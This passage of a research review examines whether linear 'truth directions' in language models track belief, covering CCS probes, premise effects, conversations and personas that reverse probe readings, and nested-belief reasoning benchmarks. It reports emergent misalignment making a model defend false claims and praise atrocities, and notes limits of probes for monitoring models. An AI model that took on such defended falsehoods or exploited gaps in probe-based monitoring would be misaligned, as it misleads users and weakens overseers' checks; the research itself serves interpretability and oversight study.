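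These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and asked whether each was positive. They also told it that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. Two other methods that don't use labels did the same. In another version, the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", and many of the CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart.

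However, the first experiment does not establish that the probe reads a representation of what Alice believes. As the researchers acknowledge, the probe could instead detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Another experiment avoids this problem by leaving out her opinion on the text being classified. The prompt shows Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always misclassifies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while accuracy on other topics stayed high. These probes might still have learned to reverse the answer for companies without representing anyone's opinion.

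Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to run into the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be internally consistent. Farquhar and colleagues think a model would have far too many truth-like features to list, whereas Burns had suggested there might be few enough for researchers to list them and then pick out the model's own.

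### Truth in a context

Even when a text includes no character such as Alice, the truth of a sentence often depends on what comes before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues examined this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using a premise followed by a hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that a picture shows four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet.

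On science questions in Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe trained on hypotheses without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. A direction learned from isolated sentences can thus track whether a sentence is true given the preceding text more closely than whether it is true.

Irrelevant text can also change the reading. With this kind of training, random characters or an unrelated statement in place of the premise typically moved the probability about as much as the real premise did. When the training included premises, the irrelevant text moved it a little over half as much as the real premise.

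Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect" to test whether the network follows what a text asserts or its own assessment. The label should remove or reverse the premise's support if the network follows the text, and make no difference if it uses its own assessment. In the example above, labelling a supporting premise incorrect reduced the average from 0.78 to 0.59, which was still above 0.50, so neither description fits completely. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version followed the labels more than the version without instruction tuning.

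To test whether the direction plays a causal role, the researchers moved the premises' activations towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. The probability of hypotheses the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of hypotheses the premises contradicted rose. The network therefore seems to use the direction to draw the inference. But the researchers measured the outcome with the same direction they had changed, not with the model's answers.

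### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed truth directions through whole dialogues, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions and recorded activations at the answer, using both "Yes" and "No" for every question. Their margin score adds up how much higher the probe rates the factual answer a⁺ than the other answer a⁻:

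margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's output before conversion to a probability. A positive margin means the direction mostly separates the answers correctly, and a negative margin means it reverses them.

They first ran a control in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and two examples with reversed answers follow. The margin for new science questions became negative, so the direction had been tracking something like the expected answer. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled by the facts. The results below use the new probe's more robust direction unless stated otherwise.

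They then replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, though it still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly.

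The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because some questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answer. The researchers chose the layer partly for its accuracy on general questions after the conversation, which favours stability for those questions. But the contrast between topics was similar in all the later layers where they could read factuality reliably. The consciousness conversation had much the same effect whether Gemma wrote its own replies or the replies were scripted.

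In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin switched back and forth as the model took each side in turn. If the arguments had gradually persuaded the model, the margin should have drifted instead. Lampinen and colleagues therefore describe the changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes. An extra exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies, moved the margin most of the way back towards the facts but not above zero.

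Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Unusual claims in the text are therefore not enough to change the margin much. It also seems to matter whether the model's own turns present them as its view or as fiction.

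In some conversations, steering a model along the same direction can have opposite effects at the beginning and at the end. The researchers found a direction before the answer that biased the model towards "Yes" when nothing preceded the question, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. The consciousness conversation did not reverse the effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the main result, and the 4-billion one showed little change.

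### Historical personas

The role-play account suggests that giving a model a persona should change a probe's output. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that several ways of doing so changed the output very little. They used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and compared two kinds of false statement. Era-believed statements are ones the persona would have accepted, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Era-false statements are ones people could already recognise as false at the time. Both kinds are false by present-day knowledge, so the comparison varies only whether the persona would agree.

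The researchers trained truth probes on plain statements and set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then tested three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B:

- Persona fine-tuning uses 300 answers to ordinary questions, written in character.
- Character training starts from a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer replies that fit it, and then trains on its own introspective texts in character.
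- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful material, in this case bad medical advice. It involves no historical persona.

To test commitment, researchers put a false claim into the model's previous turn, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. Another language model judged the replies.

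| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed the model's answers much more than the probe's readings. The model answered 98.4% of questions about its identity in character, yet it usually retracted the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the persona. It didn't retract everything it was challenged on, since it defended 64.9% of claims that were true both in the persona's time and now. The probe's scores also partly predicted which statements the model would defend. It defended about 27% of statements scoring one standard deviation above the average, compared with 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below.

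The order of the other two rows is less certain. The +0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, not for era-believed ones. The +0.124 is the shift for era-believed statements relative to era-false ones at layer 30, but at layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, that difference was +0.201. The difference also depends on the probe, because character training rotates the truth direction. With a probe from the original model, it was only +0.04 at layer 56, but it rose to +0.39 when the researchers reset the scale for the trained model.

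Emergent misalignment also made the model defend false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, where the probe had barely moved. Its 56% therefore reflects this general tendency as well as any change in worldview.

A system prompt describing the persona lowered the scores of all kinds of statements, but era-believed statements fell less than era-false ones for all 15 personas. This smaller drop doesn't mean that the model came to treat Darwin's mistakes as true. A separate probe could tell era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). The network may therefore represent "Darwin would accept this" as an attributed belief, separately from "this is true". But the instructions for writing the statements asked for superseded theories in the era-believed group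 and included fabricated historical claims in the era-false group, so the probe may have learned to recognise the type of claim.

### Why the findings do not yet fit together

Lampinen and colleagues found that a role can reverse the truth direction on some topics, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts and light fine-tuning leave it mostly unchanged. The results may differ partly because Lampinen and colleagues measured the margin between true and false answers to the same question, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far certain false statements moved. Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether modern truths that the persona's era rejected were represented as less true after prompting or persona fine-tuning, and found no clear sign of this.

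The studies also differ in where they place the statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, where they are not claims by the persona, while Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's turn. This difference probably isn't the main explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored the statements in the model's turn.

Persona experiments by von Klinski and colleagues make two other explanations less likely. The researchers asked three models to answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put both the character's answer and the correct one after the same persona prompt. Several probes failed, including one that scored 0.90 when only the false answers had a persona prompt but 0.33 when both did. Their own probe scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.9 on the other two models,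 including Gemma 3 27B.

Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals in the same model. Both studies put the answers in the model's turn and trained probes on data that included answers that instructions had made false, so neither the choice of model nor the position of the answers can explain the conflict by itself. One remaining difference is that von Klinski and colleagues used a single prompt, while the reversals came after several turns of conversation.

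The results of Schouten and colleagues suggest why that might matter. A prompt like "You are a staunch flat-earther" contains no claims about the Earth, whereas each earlier reply in the chakra conversation is an assertion that could act as a premise for the next question. But assertions alone can't explain the two-sided argument, where both positions remained in the text and the margin still depended on whose turn it was. The network would also have to give more weight to what the current speaker had said.

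This is still a guess, because the studies used different questions and read the activations at different tokens. An experiment could settle much of it by using one probe and one set of questions in Gemma 3 27B. The model could play a flat-earther in three settings: after a system prompt, in a long conversation that states no relevant facts, and in a long conversation full of flat-earth claims. If only the last setting reversed the probe's reading, the accumulated claims would matter more than the role. If both conversations reversed it, playing the role for long enough would be the better explanation.

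### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a representation of belief. They are matters of degree, and no single one is enough.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where there is good reason to expect the model to have true beliefs. Truth directions generally meet this standard for plain facts without a misleading context. They fall short when an instruction favours a wrong answer, and CCS fell short when Alice's opinion was in the prompt. The standard is hard to apply to the chakra conversation because the reading and the model's answers are both inaccurate, and it is unclear whether one should still expect the model to have true beliefs.

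A representation is coherent if negating or rephrasing a statement, or combining it with others, has the right effect on the reading. CCS requires one kind of coherence, but the proof by Farquhar and colleagues shows that this guarantees little. Schouten and colleagues found that supporting and contradicting premises usually moved the reading in the right direction, but random characters also moved it, which they should not have done. The question Sturgeon and colleagues used to test whether the model reasons from a claim also tests coherence, but in the model's answers rather than its activations.

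The third standard, uniformity, requires that belief be decoded the same way in every domain. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a direction flips depending on the subject, that counts as a different way of decoding, so the reversals for chakras but not for science facts clearly fail this standard. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a less binary view, in which a general truth direction exists alongside domain-specific ones. That would explain why some probes work on new subjects and others don't.

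Finally, the model must use the representation to produce its output, and the evidence for this is thin. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer, so they could not test whether those activations had caused it, and Sturgeon and colleagues showed only a correlation with behaviour. The intervention on premises is stronger evidence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that domain-specific directions steer models better than general ones do. One explanation it considers is that a general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the model would not use the directions best suited to monitoring it across many subjects.

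None of the truth directions in these experiments has been shown to meet all four standards, and one that did might still not represent the model's own belief. A good representation of what a well-informed scientist believes would also meet them, because it would be accurate and coherent, work across subjects, and help the model write the scientist's lines. The standards also apply to a representation at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable it must be during a conversation, so a reversal could be a change of belief, a change of role or a failure of the probe.

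### The model, the role and the fact

Von Klinski and colleagues propose a practical definition of what a model itself treats as true, namely whatever its default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to check for consistency, but kept only questions the assistant answered correctly. On those questions, a probe that tracked the facts would give the same readings as one that tracked the assistant's beliefs.

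To separate the two, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong, for example because of a common misconception. They could add a persona with a different wrong answer and score all three answers along a direction at the same point in the text. If the assistant's mistake scored highest, the direction would be tracking the default belief. If the persona's mistake scored highest, it would be tracking the role. If the correct answer scored highest, the network would contain information missing from its usual answers.

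It is also debatable whether the default assistant should count as the model itself. On the role-play view, the assistant is another persona, which developers have trained the model to adopt unless the context suggests a different one. A "belief of the model" would then be the belief of its most common role. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that prompting and persona fine-tuning may select a character the model can already play, while emergent misalignment changes associations that many characters share. This distinction could hold even if the assistant is a persona. Researchers could test it by checking whether a false belief instilled by training persists when the model plays someone who would reject it.

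In a story, "true" can also mean true according to the text. When a text says that Anna's cup is really red, the reality router retrieves that color, and the model has no other information about the cup. None of these studies tested whether the router uses a truth direction. A story set on a flat Earth would be a good test, because the narration, the facts and a character's belief about the Earth's shape could all differ.

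## Beliefs about beliefs

Characters in a story can have beliefs about one another's beliefs as well as about the world. Anne may know that the ball is in the basket, think that Bob thinks it is in the box, and be wrong about what Bob thinks she thinks. A belief's order is the number of agents in the chain, so "the ball is in the basket" has order zero, "Bob thinks the ball is in the box" has order one, and "Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the box" has order two.

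A system that kept a separate record for every chain would soon need a great many. With n agents, the number of chains of order k is

n(n − 1)^(k − 1)

if nobody comes directly after themselves, as in "Anne thinks Anne thinks". For five agents, that makes 5 first-order chains, 20 second-order, 80 third-order and 320 fourth-order ones. For ten agents, there are 7,290 fourth-order chains. Logicians avoid such a list by storing one relation per agent and working out any chain from those relations when they need it.

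### Possible worlds

A possible world is one way things might be, in which every statement is either true or false. Each agent i has an accessibility relation Rᵢ, which links a world w to the worlds that the agent considers possible when w is the real one. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of those worlds:

Bᵢφ holds at w exactly when φ holds in every w′ with Rᵢ(w, w′)

To find out whether Anne thinks Bob thinks φ, one follows Anne's links from the real world, then Bob's links from each world reached, and checks whether φ holds in every world where those links end. Longer chains only need more steps with the same relations. The resources required depend mainly on the number of worlds, because m independent yes-or-no facts give 2^m worlds, and a relation between |W| worlds is a table with |W|² entries.

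Knowledge and belief need different relations. Nobody can know something false, so the real world must be among those that a knower considers possible. A relation that links every world to itself is called reflexive, and it guarantees that whatever the agent knows is true. Sally's relation in the false-belief story can't be reflexive, because the marble is really in the box and she considers only worlds where it is in the basket.

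*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) demonstrates the difference with simulated robots that watch four boxes on eight shelves, which can be arranged in 70 ways. Each robot's camera covers only some of the shelves. A program learned every robot's relation from reports such as "I know shelf 7 is occupied" or "I do not know". One camera was stuck and always showed a box on shelf 7, so its robot reported knowing this even in the 35 arrangements where the shelf was empty. On a scale where 1 means fully reflexive, the working robots' relations scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the faulty robot's scored 0.48. When Sulc forced the relations to be exactly reflexive, the program could not fit any of the faulty robot's 39 false reports.

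The usual logic of belief, KD45, drops reflexivity but still requires an agent to consider at least one world possible, because otherwise the agent would count as believing every statement. It also requires agents to be right about what they themselves believe and don't believe, so "Anne thinks Anne thinks" adds nothing to "Anne thinks".

### Anne, Bob and the ball

In classical logic, somebody has to write the relations down. Sulc trained a small neural network to work them out from a story like this one:

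Anne and Bob walk into the kitchen, where a ball is in the box. Bob leaves, and Anne then puts the ball in the basket.

Two events concern the ball: e₁ puts it in the box and e₂ moves it to the basket. Each world is one possible selection of these events, and the last event selected determines where the ball is. The network estimates o_p(e), the probability that person p saw event e, and a formula turns these estimates into p's relation. For any world w′ whose events all belong to w,

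A_p[w, w′] = the minimum over all events e in w of: o_p(e) if e is in w′, and 1 − o_p(e) if it is not

The value is 0 for every other w′. So a world is accessible to the extent that it contains what p saw and leaves out what p missed.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to Bob having seen e₁ and 0.2 to Bob having seen e₂. The last column below is min(1, 1 − A + t), where t is 1 if the ball is in the box in that world and 0 otherwise.

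| World | Where the ball is | Accessibility for Bob | Support for "in the box" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ only | Box | 0.8 | 1 |
| e₁ and e₂ | Basket | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| e₂ only | Basket | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | Nowhere | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Bob's degree of belief that the ball is in the box is the smallest number in that column, 0.8. During training, Sulc used a smooth approximation to the minimum so that an error could adjust all the entries. If the correct answer is "box", training pushes the 0.8 towards 1 by lowering the estimate that Bob saw the move. The network therefore learns who saw what without being given labels for this.

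After training, the program rounds the estimates to yes or no. If W_p is the set of events that person p saw, then in world w, p believes that only the events in both w and W_p happened. Anne's relation leads from the real world to a world with both events, because she saw both. Bob's relation leads from there to the world with only e₁. So Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the box.

To produce the estimates, the program replaces one person's name with "you" throughout the story. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a small recurrent network reads the vectors in order. Sulc trained the recurrent network on 3,000 generated stories with answers to first-order questions only.

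The formula in an early version multiplied the probabilities instead of taking the minimum. This made every accessibility value tiny, so the model learned that nobody sees anything. Sulc also had to require that each person believes the ball is somewhere, because a belief that it was nowhere would have satisfied every training target of the form "not in the basket".

### What the network can and cannot do

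On newly generated stories, the network answered 95% of first-order questions and 79% of fourth-order questions correctly. The same network trained to answer directly, without applying the belief operator repeatedly, scored 68% on first-order questions and 38% on fourth-order questions. The language model gpt-oss 120B scored 95% and 66%, although its prompt stated the rule for working out the answers.

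Sulc also used Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023 with questions of order zero to four. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, each question has 15 options, so a random guess is right 6.7% of the time, and some stories include public or private deceptive claims. On the questions without deception, the modal network answered 99% of first-order questions and 90% of fourth-order questions correctly.

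The decline with order on the generated stories comes mostly from the smooth approximation used in training. For these stories, the answer to a nested question is where the ball was after the last event that everyone in the chain saw. When Sulc trained the same network on that rule directly, it scored 100% at every order.

An exact symbolic rule does as well as the network or better. Given who was in the room, it is perfect on the generated stories by construction, and it scores 100% on Hi-ToM's first-order questions and 93% on its fourth-order ones. SymbolicToM, an earlier program, also tracks beliefs explicitly. The network contributes only the step of working out who saw what from the text, and Sulc acknowledges that a parser could do that too, since the stories follow fixed templates. The network also can't handle lies, which would require a second relation to represent whom each person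 trusts.

The rounded rule also can't distinguish "Anne thinks Bob thinks" from "Bob thinks Anne thinks", because applying their relations in either order leaves the events that both of them saw. If Bob secretly watched through a window while Anne moved the ball, the rule would imply that Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the basket, although she has no idea he was there. Possible worlds can represent this case, but only if they differ in who was watching as well as in where the ball went.

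Tracking such one-sided awareness can make models more accurate. In HOPTRACE, the method that raised models' scores in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, a language model lists who observed each event and who knew about it. When the researchers kept only the set of observers, average accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points.

### Questions with fewer steps than they seem to have

Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch together as someone moves a cake for the last time. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is a fourth-order question, but a reader can ignore most of the names and answer it correctly from that one event.

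To measure this, *Beyond Belief Nesting* takes each beginning of the chain (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and finds the latest event that settles it, s₁ to s_k. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|

Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and the average is 2.07. In stories without claims, the kind that Sulc used, none of the 75 fourth-order questions has an effective order of four, and one or two events determine the answer to 63 of them. For 89.3% of the 75, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter chain or the object's real location. The modal network's 90% score is therefore weaker evidence of fourth-order reasoning than it appears.

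The same problem affects Hi-ToM scores for language models. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, gave four models 80 questions of each order and prompted them to reason step by step:

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
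| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.4 did better on fourth-order questions than on second-order ones, which would be strange if each extra name made a question harder. Shortcuts may explain this. Across the whole benchmark, answering for a shorter chain or giving the real location would produce the correct answer to 66.7% of second-order questions and 85.0% of fourth-order ones.

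Lei and colleagues also had the models rewrite the story as the first character saw it, then rewrite that version as the second character would see it, and so on. With this method, the four models scored between 98.5% and 100%. However, Hi-ToM scores from different studies are hard to compare. With step-by-step prompts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.3% overall in Lei and colleagues' study but 70.6% in *Beyond Belief Nesting*. The studies selected different questions, and 138 of the benchmark's 600 questions appear twice with conflicting official answers.

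The researchers behind *Beyond Belief Nesting* wrote new stories in which every question has full effective order. These are the scores of current models that answered directly:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
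| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

Extended thinking raised the four models' scores a lot, to averages of 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. People also struggled in a small pilot with three stories that they could not reread. They answered 6.7% of these fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of fourth-order control questions that allowed shortcuts. As with Ullman's altered stories, a low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks theory of mind.

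### Answers that stop too early

When models answer nested belief questions incorrectly, they often give the correct answer to a simpler question. Among fourth-order errors, 75% in Gemma 4 31B and 50% in Qwen3-32B, both open-weight models, repeated the answer to a shorter chain. Most second-order errors gave the last-named agent's own belief, such as what Bob actually thinks when the question was what Anne thinks Bob thinks.

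The researchers blocked attention to one paragraph of the story at a time to find out which part produced the model's answer. When the model was right, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled the whole chain had the largest effect, making the answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When the model gave the answer to a shorter chain, blocking the paragraph that settled that chain usually had the largest effect (in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3), so the errors came from retrieving the wrong event.

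Swapping activations showed that information about each agent moved from that agent's name to the end of the prompt without passing through the other names. If the network had first built Anne's view and then found Bob's view within it, one might expect Bob's information to depend on Anne's. The results look more like a single search that uses all the names as clues, which can easily return an event that fits only some of them.

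### Does a nested belief have its own place in the network?

In the appendices to their study of belief and reality, Steele and colleagues used short texts in which, for example, Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model had to complete the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer only 9% of the time and usually named the real colour instead, while the version tuned to follow instructions was right 94% of the time. All the base models they tested, up to 32 billion parameters, failed. But when a prompt led the 7- and 14-billion-parameter base models through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, both answered almost perfectly, so they seem to have had the ability but not used it without that guidance.

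Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed, but not reliably. It scored 88% on one kind of second-order story but only 57% to 65% on the kind about an object that someone had moved. On those stories, its accuracy depended heavily on which location came first in the text.

Steele and colleagues then tested whether second-order beliefs use the value slot, the few directions that hold an attributed colour. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions trained to control first-order answers had 90% of their usual effect on second-order answers, and directions trained on second-order answers had 100% of their usual effect on first-order answers. They conclude that nested beliefs reuse the value slot for first-order beliefs.

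This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. In the cup example, Anna is right about what Ben thinks, so a model that ignored "Anna thinks" would still give the right answer and use the first-order slot. Gemma and Qwen3 often made this error, reporting the last-named agent's own belief.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using stories about deception, where the nested belief and the first-order belief are different colours. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, nested and first-order questions had separate routers, the sets of directions that select whose version the model reports. Neither router affected the other kind of question, so this model distinguishes the two kinds internally. Each of the two results comes from only one model, and the models are different. It is also unclear whether the nested router represents particular people or only the depth of the question,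 which would not distinguish "Anna thinks Ben thinks" from "Ben thinks Anna thinks".

### Learning only first-order beliefs

Training text for language models contains nested beliefs, so the models' successes don't show whether the ability to handle such beliefs follows from simpler skills. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained transformers from scratch on about a million Sally-type questions, all first-order. The stories had four to six characters and three or four containers. The main model, with 370 million parameters, learned first-order questions almost perfectly. It then answered roughly 56% to 79% of second-order questions correctly, depending on the type of story, and about 38% to 69% of third-order ones.

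Wang and Wang compare these scores with random guessing among the containers, which would be right 33% or 25% of the time, and conclude that networks can generalise to higher orders spontaneously. They also note that accuracy fell most between first and second order, and liken this to children's development, in which reasoning about beliefs within beliefs is a new kind of achievement.

Random guessing is too easy a comparison, however, because a network that ignored Jack and treated the question as first-order would often be right. In these stories, each character may move the object on leaving. If Oliver is still there when Jack leaves, the correct answer to what Oliver thinks Jack thinks is Jack's belief. In all other cases, the study's rule makes the correct answer Oliver's own belief.

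The study's design allows an estimate of how often. With n characters and m cases of one character seeing another leave, the first-named character saw the second leave in m/(n(n − 1)) of all ordered pairs. Call this share d. If the questions draw pairs and containers evenly, then with q containers, always giving the first character's own belief is right with probability

(1 − d) + d/q

The table compares this shortcut with the network's second-order accuracy in stories with three containers.

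| Characters | Departures seen by another character | Network | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% |

The network barely matched the shortcut in the simplest stories and did worse in all the others. The largest models, with about a billion parameters, scored just above 80%, which the shortcut can also reach, so these scores are not evidence that the network learned to nest beliefs. Separate scores for the cases where Oliver saw Jack leave would be more informative, because there the shortcut succeeds only by chance. Sulc's comparison also suggests that the ability to nest beliefs does not follow automatically from first-order training. With that training alone, the network that answered directly did poorly at fourth order, and the other network did better because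 of its built-in belief operator.

### One point for everyone's beliefs

Another way to avoid the growing number of chains is not to represent them. Tasha Kim proposes a method that does this, called Geometric Belief Spaces, in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Each agent has a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and the method combines all the lists into a single point in three-dimensional space. The point moves as agents observe things and exchange information. Each update brings an agent's beliefs closer to its own observations and to the beliefs of its nearest neighbours.

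For up to 40 agents, the geometric method's time per update grew roughly in proportion to n^0.95, where n is the number of agents, compared with n^1.80 for a method with second-order beliefs. Doubling the number of agents would make an update take about twice as long with the geometric method and three and a half times as long with the other. At 40 agents, the geometric method was 17 times faster.

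It is less clear that the geometry improves decisions. In a search task with 15 agents, the geometric method and averaging everyone's beliefs each succeeded in 80% of trials, while the second-order method succeeded in 70%. Each method had only ten trials, so these differences mean little. When 40% of observations were misleading, 95% of agents chose the right option with the geometric method and 76% with averaging. But the geometric method also gave less weight to observations far from the group's average, and without this filter it scored 76% too. The filter may explain the whole advantage, and it could also be added to simple averaging.

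The method gains this speed by leaving out nested beliefs. The point represents what each agent believes about the world but not what Anne thinks Bob believes, so two situations that differ only in that respect have the same point. Kim leaves nested beliefs as an open problem. The updates also draw neighbouring agents towards agreement, which helps a team trying to find the truth together, but a false-belief task requires Sally's belief to stay the same while Anne's changes.

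## Networks that infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour

In most earlier tests, a text stated or implied what each character had seen. An observer who only watches someone move has to infer beliefs from actions, and the same action can have many explanations. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the return box.

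### Working backwards from an action

Bayesian inverse planning starts with a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and uses Bayes' rule to run it in reverse. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single action as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

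A is the action, D the agent's desires, S the situation and P what the agent perceives. B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after perceiving P. From right to left, the factors are how plausible the explanation was beforehand, what the agent would see in that situation, how its beliefs would change, and how likely it would then be to act as it did. People don't always choose the best action, so the model makes the probability of each action a proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward minus its cost and β is how reliably the agent picks the best action.

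Suppose Dana walks past a café that is open, but the blinds are down, so she can't tell. The observer initially assigns a 70% chance to her liking coffee and, independently, an 80% chance to her believing the café is open. The effort of going in lowers her utility by 1, a coffee raises it by 3 if she likes coffee and by 0 if she doesn't, and walking past leaves it unchanged. With β = 1, she walks past with a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, if she likes coffee and thinks the café is open. In the other three cases, she would expect to gain nothing from the effort of going in, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

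| Dana's desire and belief | Before | Chance of walking past | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes coffee, thinks the café is open | 56% | 12% | 17.2% |
| Likes coffee, thinks it is closed | 14% | 73% | 26.3% |
| Dislikes coffee, thinks it is open | 24% | 73% | 45.2% |
| Dislikes coffee, thinks it is closed | 6% | 73% | 11.3% |

The probability that Dana dislikes coffee rises from 30% to 56%, and the probability that she thinks the café is closed rises from 20% to 38%. But a false belief and a dislike of coffee predict her walking past equally well, so the odds between the second and third rows stay at 14 to 24. If she then buys a coffee at another café that she knows is open, with the same effort and reward, the probability of the second row rises to 43% and that of the third falls to 23%.

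In the experiments by Baker and colleagues, people watched a student look for lunch. The student could see a Korean food truck but walked past it and around a building, found a Lebanese truck there, and went back to the Korean one. People concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. The model gave similar ratings. In the 2011 study, it matched people's judgements substantially better than a version in which the student always knew where every truck was, or one in which his beliefs never changed.

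People also consider explanations other than false beliefs and stable preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which looked at similar choices between places to eat, one explanation was time inconsistency, as when someone plans to eat well but gives in to temptation on the way. People rated it lower than false beliefs and preferences, but an inverse planner can infer it only if someone has built it into the model.

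The main practical weakness of the method is that somebody has to specify the possible worlds, the rewards and how agents plan, and the inference becomes computationally demanding as these grow. This was feasible for three trucks and two parking spaces, but such specifications are rarely available for real behaviour.

### Learning to read many agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to learn the inference instead. Their network, ToMnet, watches simulated agents move around a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. It has three parts:

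- The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes τⱼ into a vector and adds them up: e_char = Σ f(τⱼ).
- The mental-state net combines e_char with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to produce another vector, e_mental.
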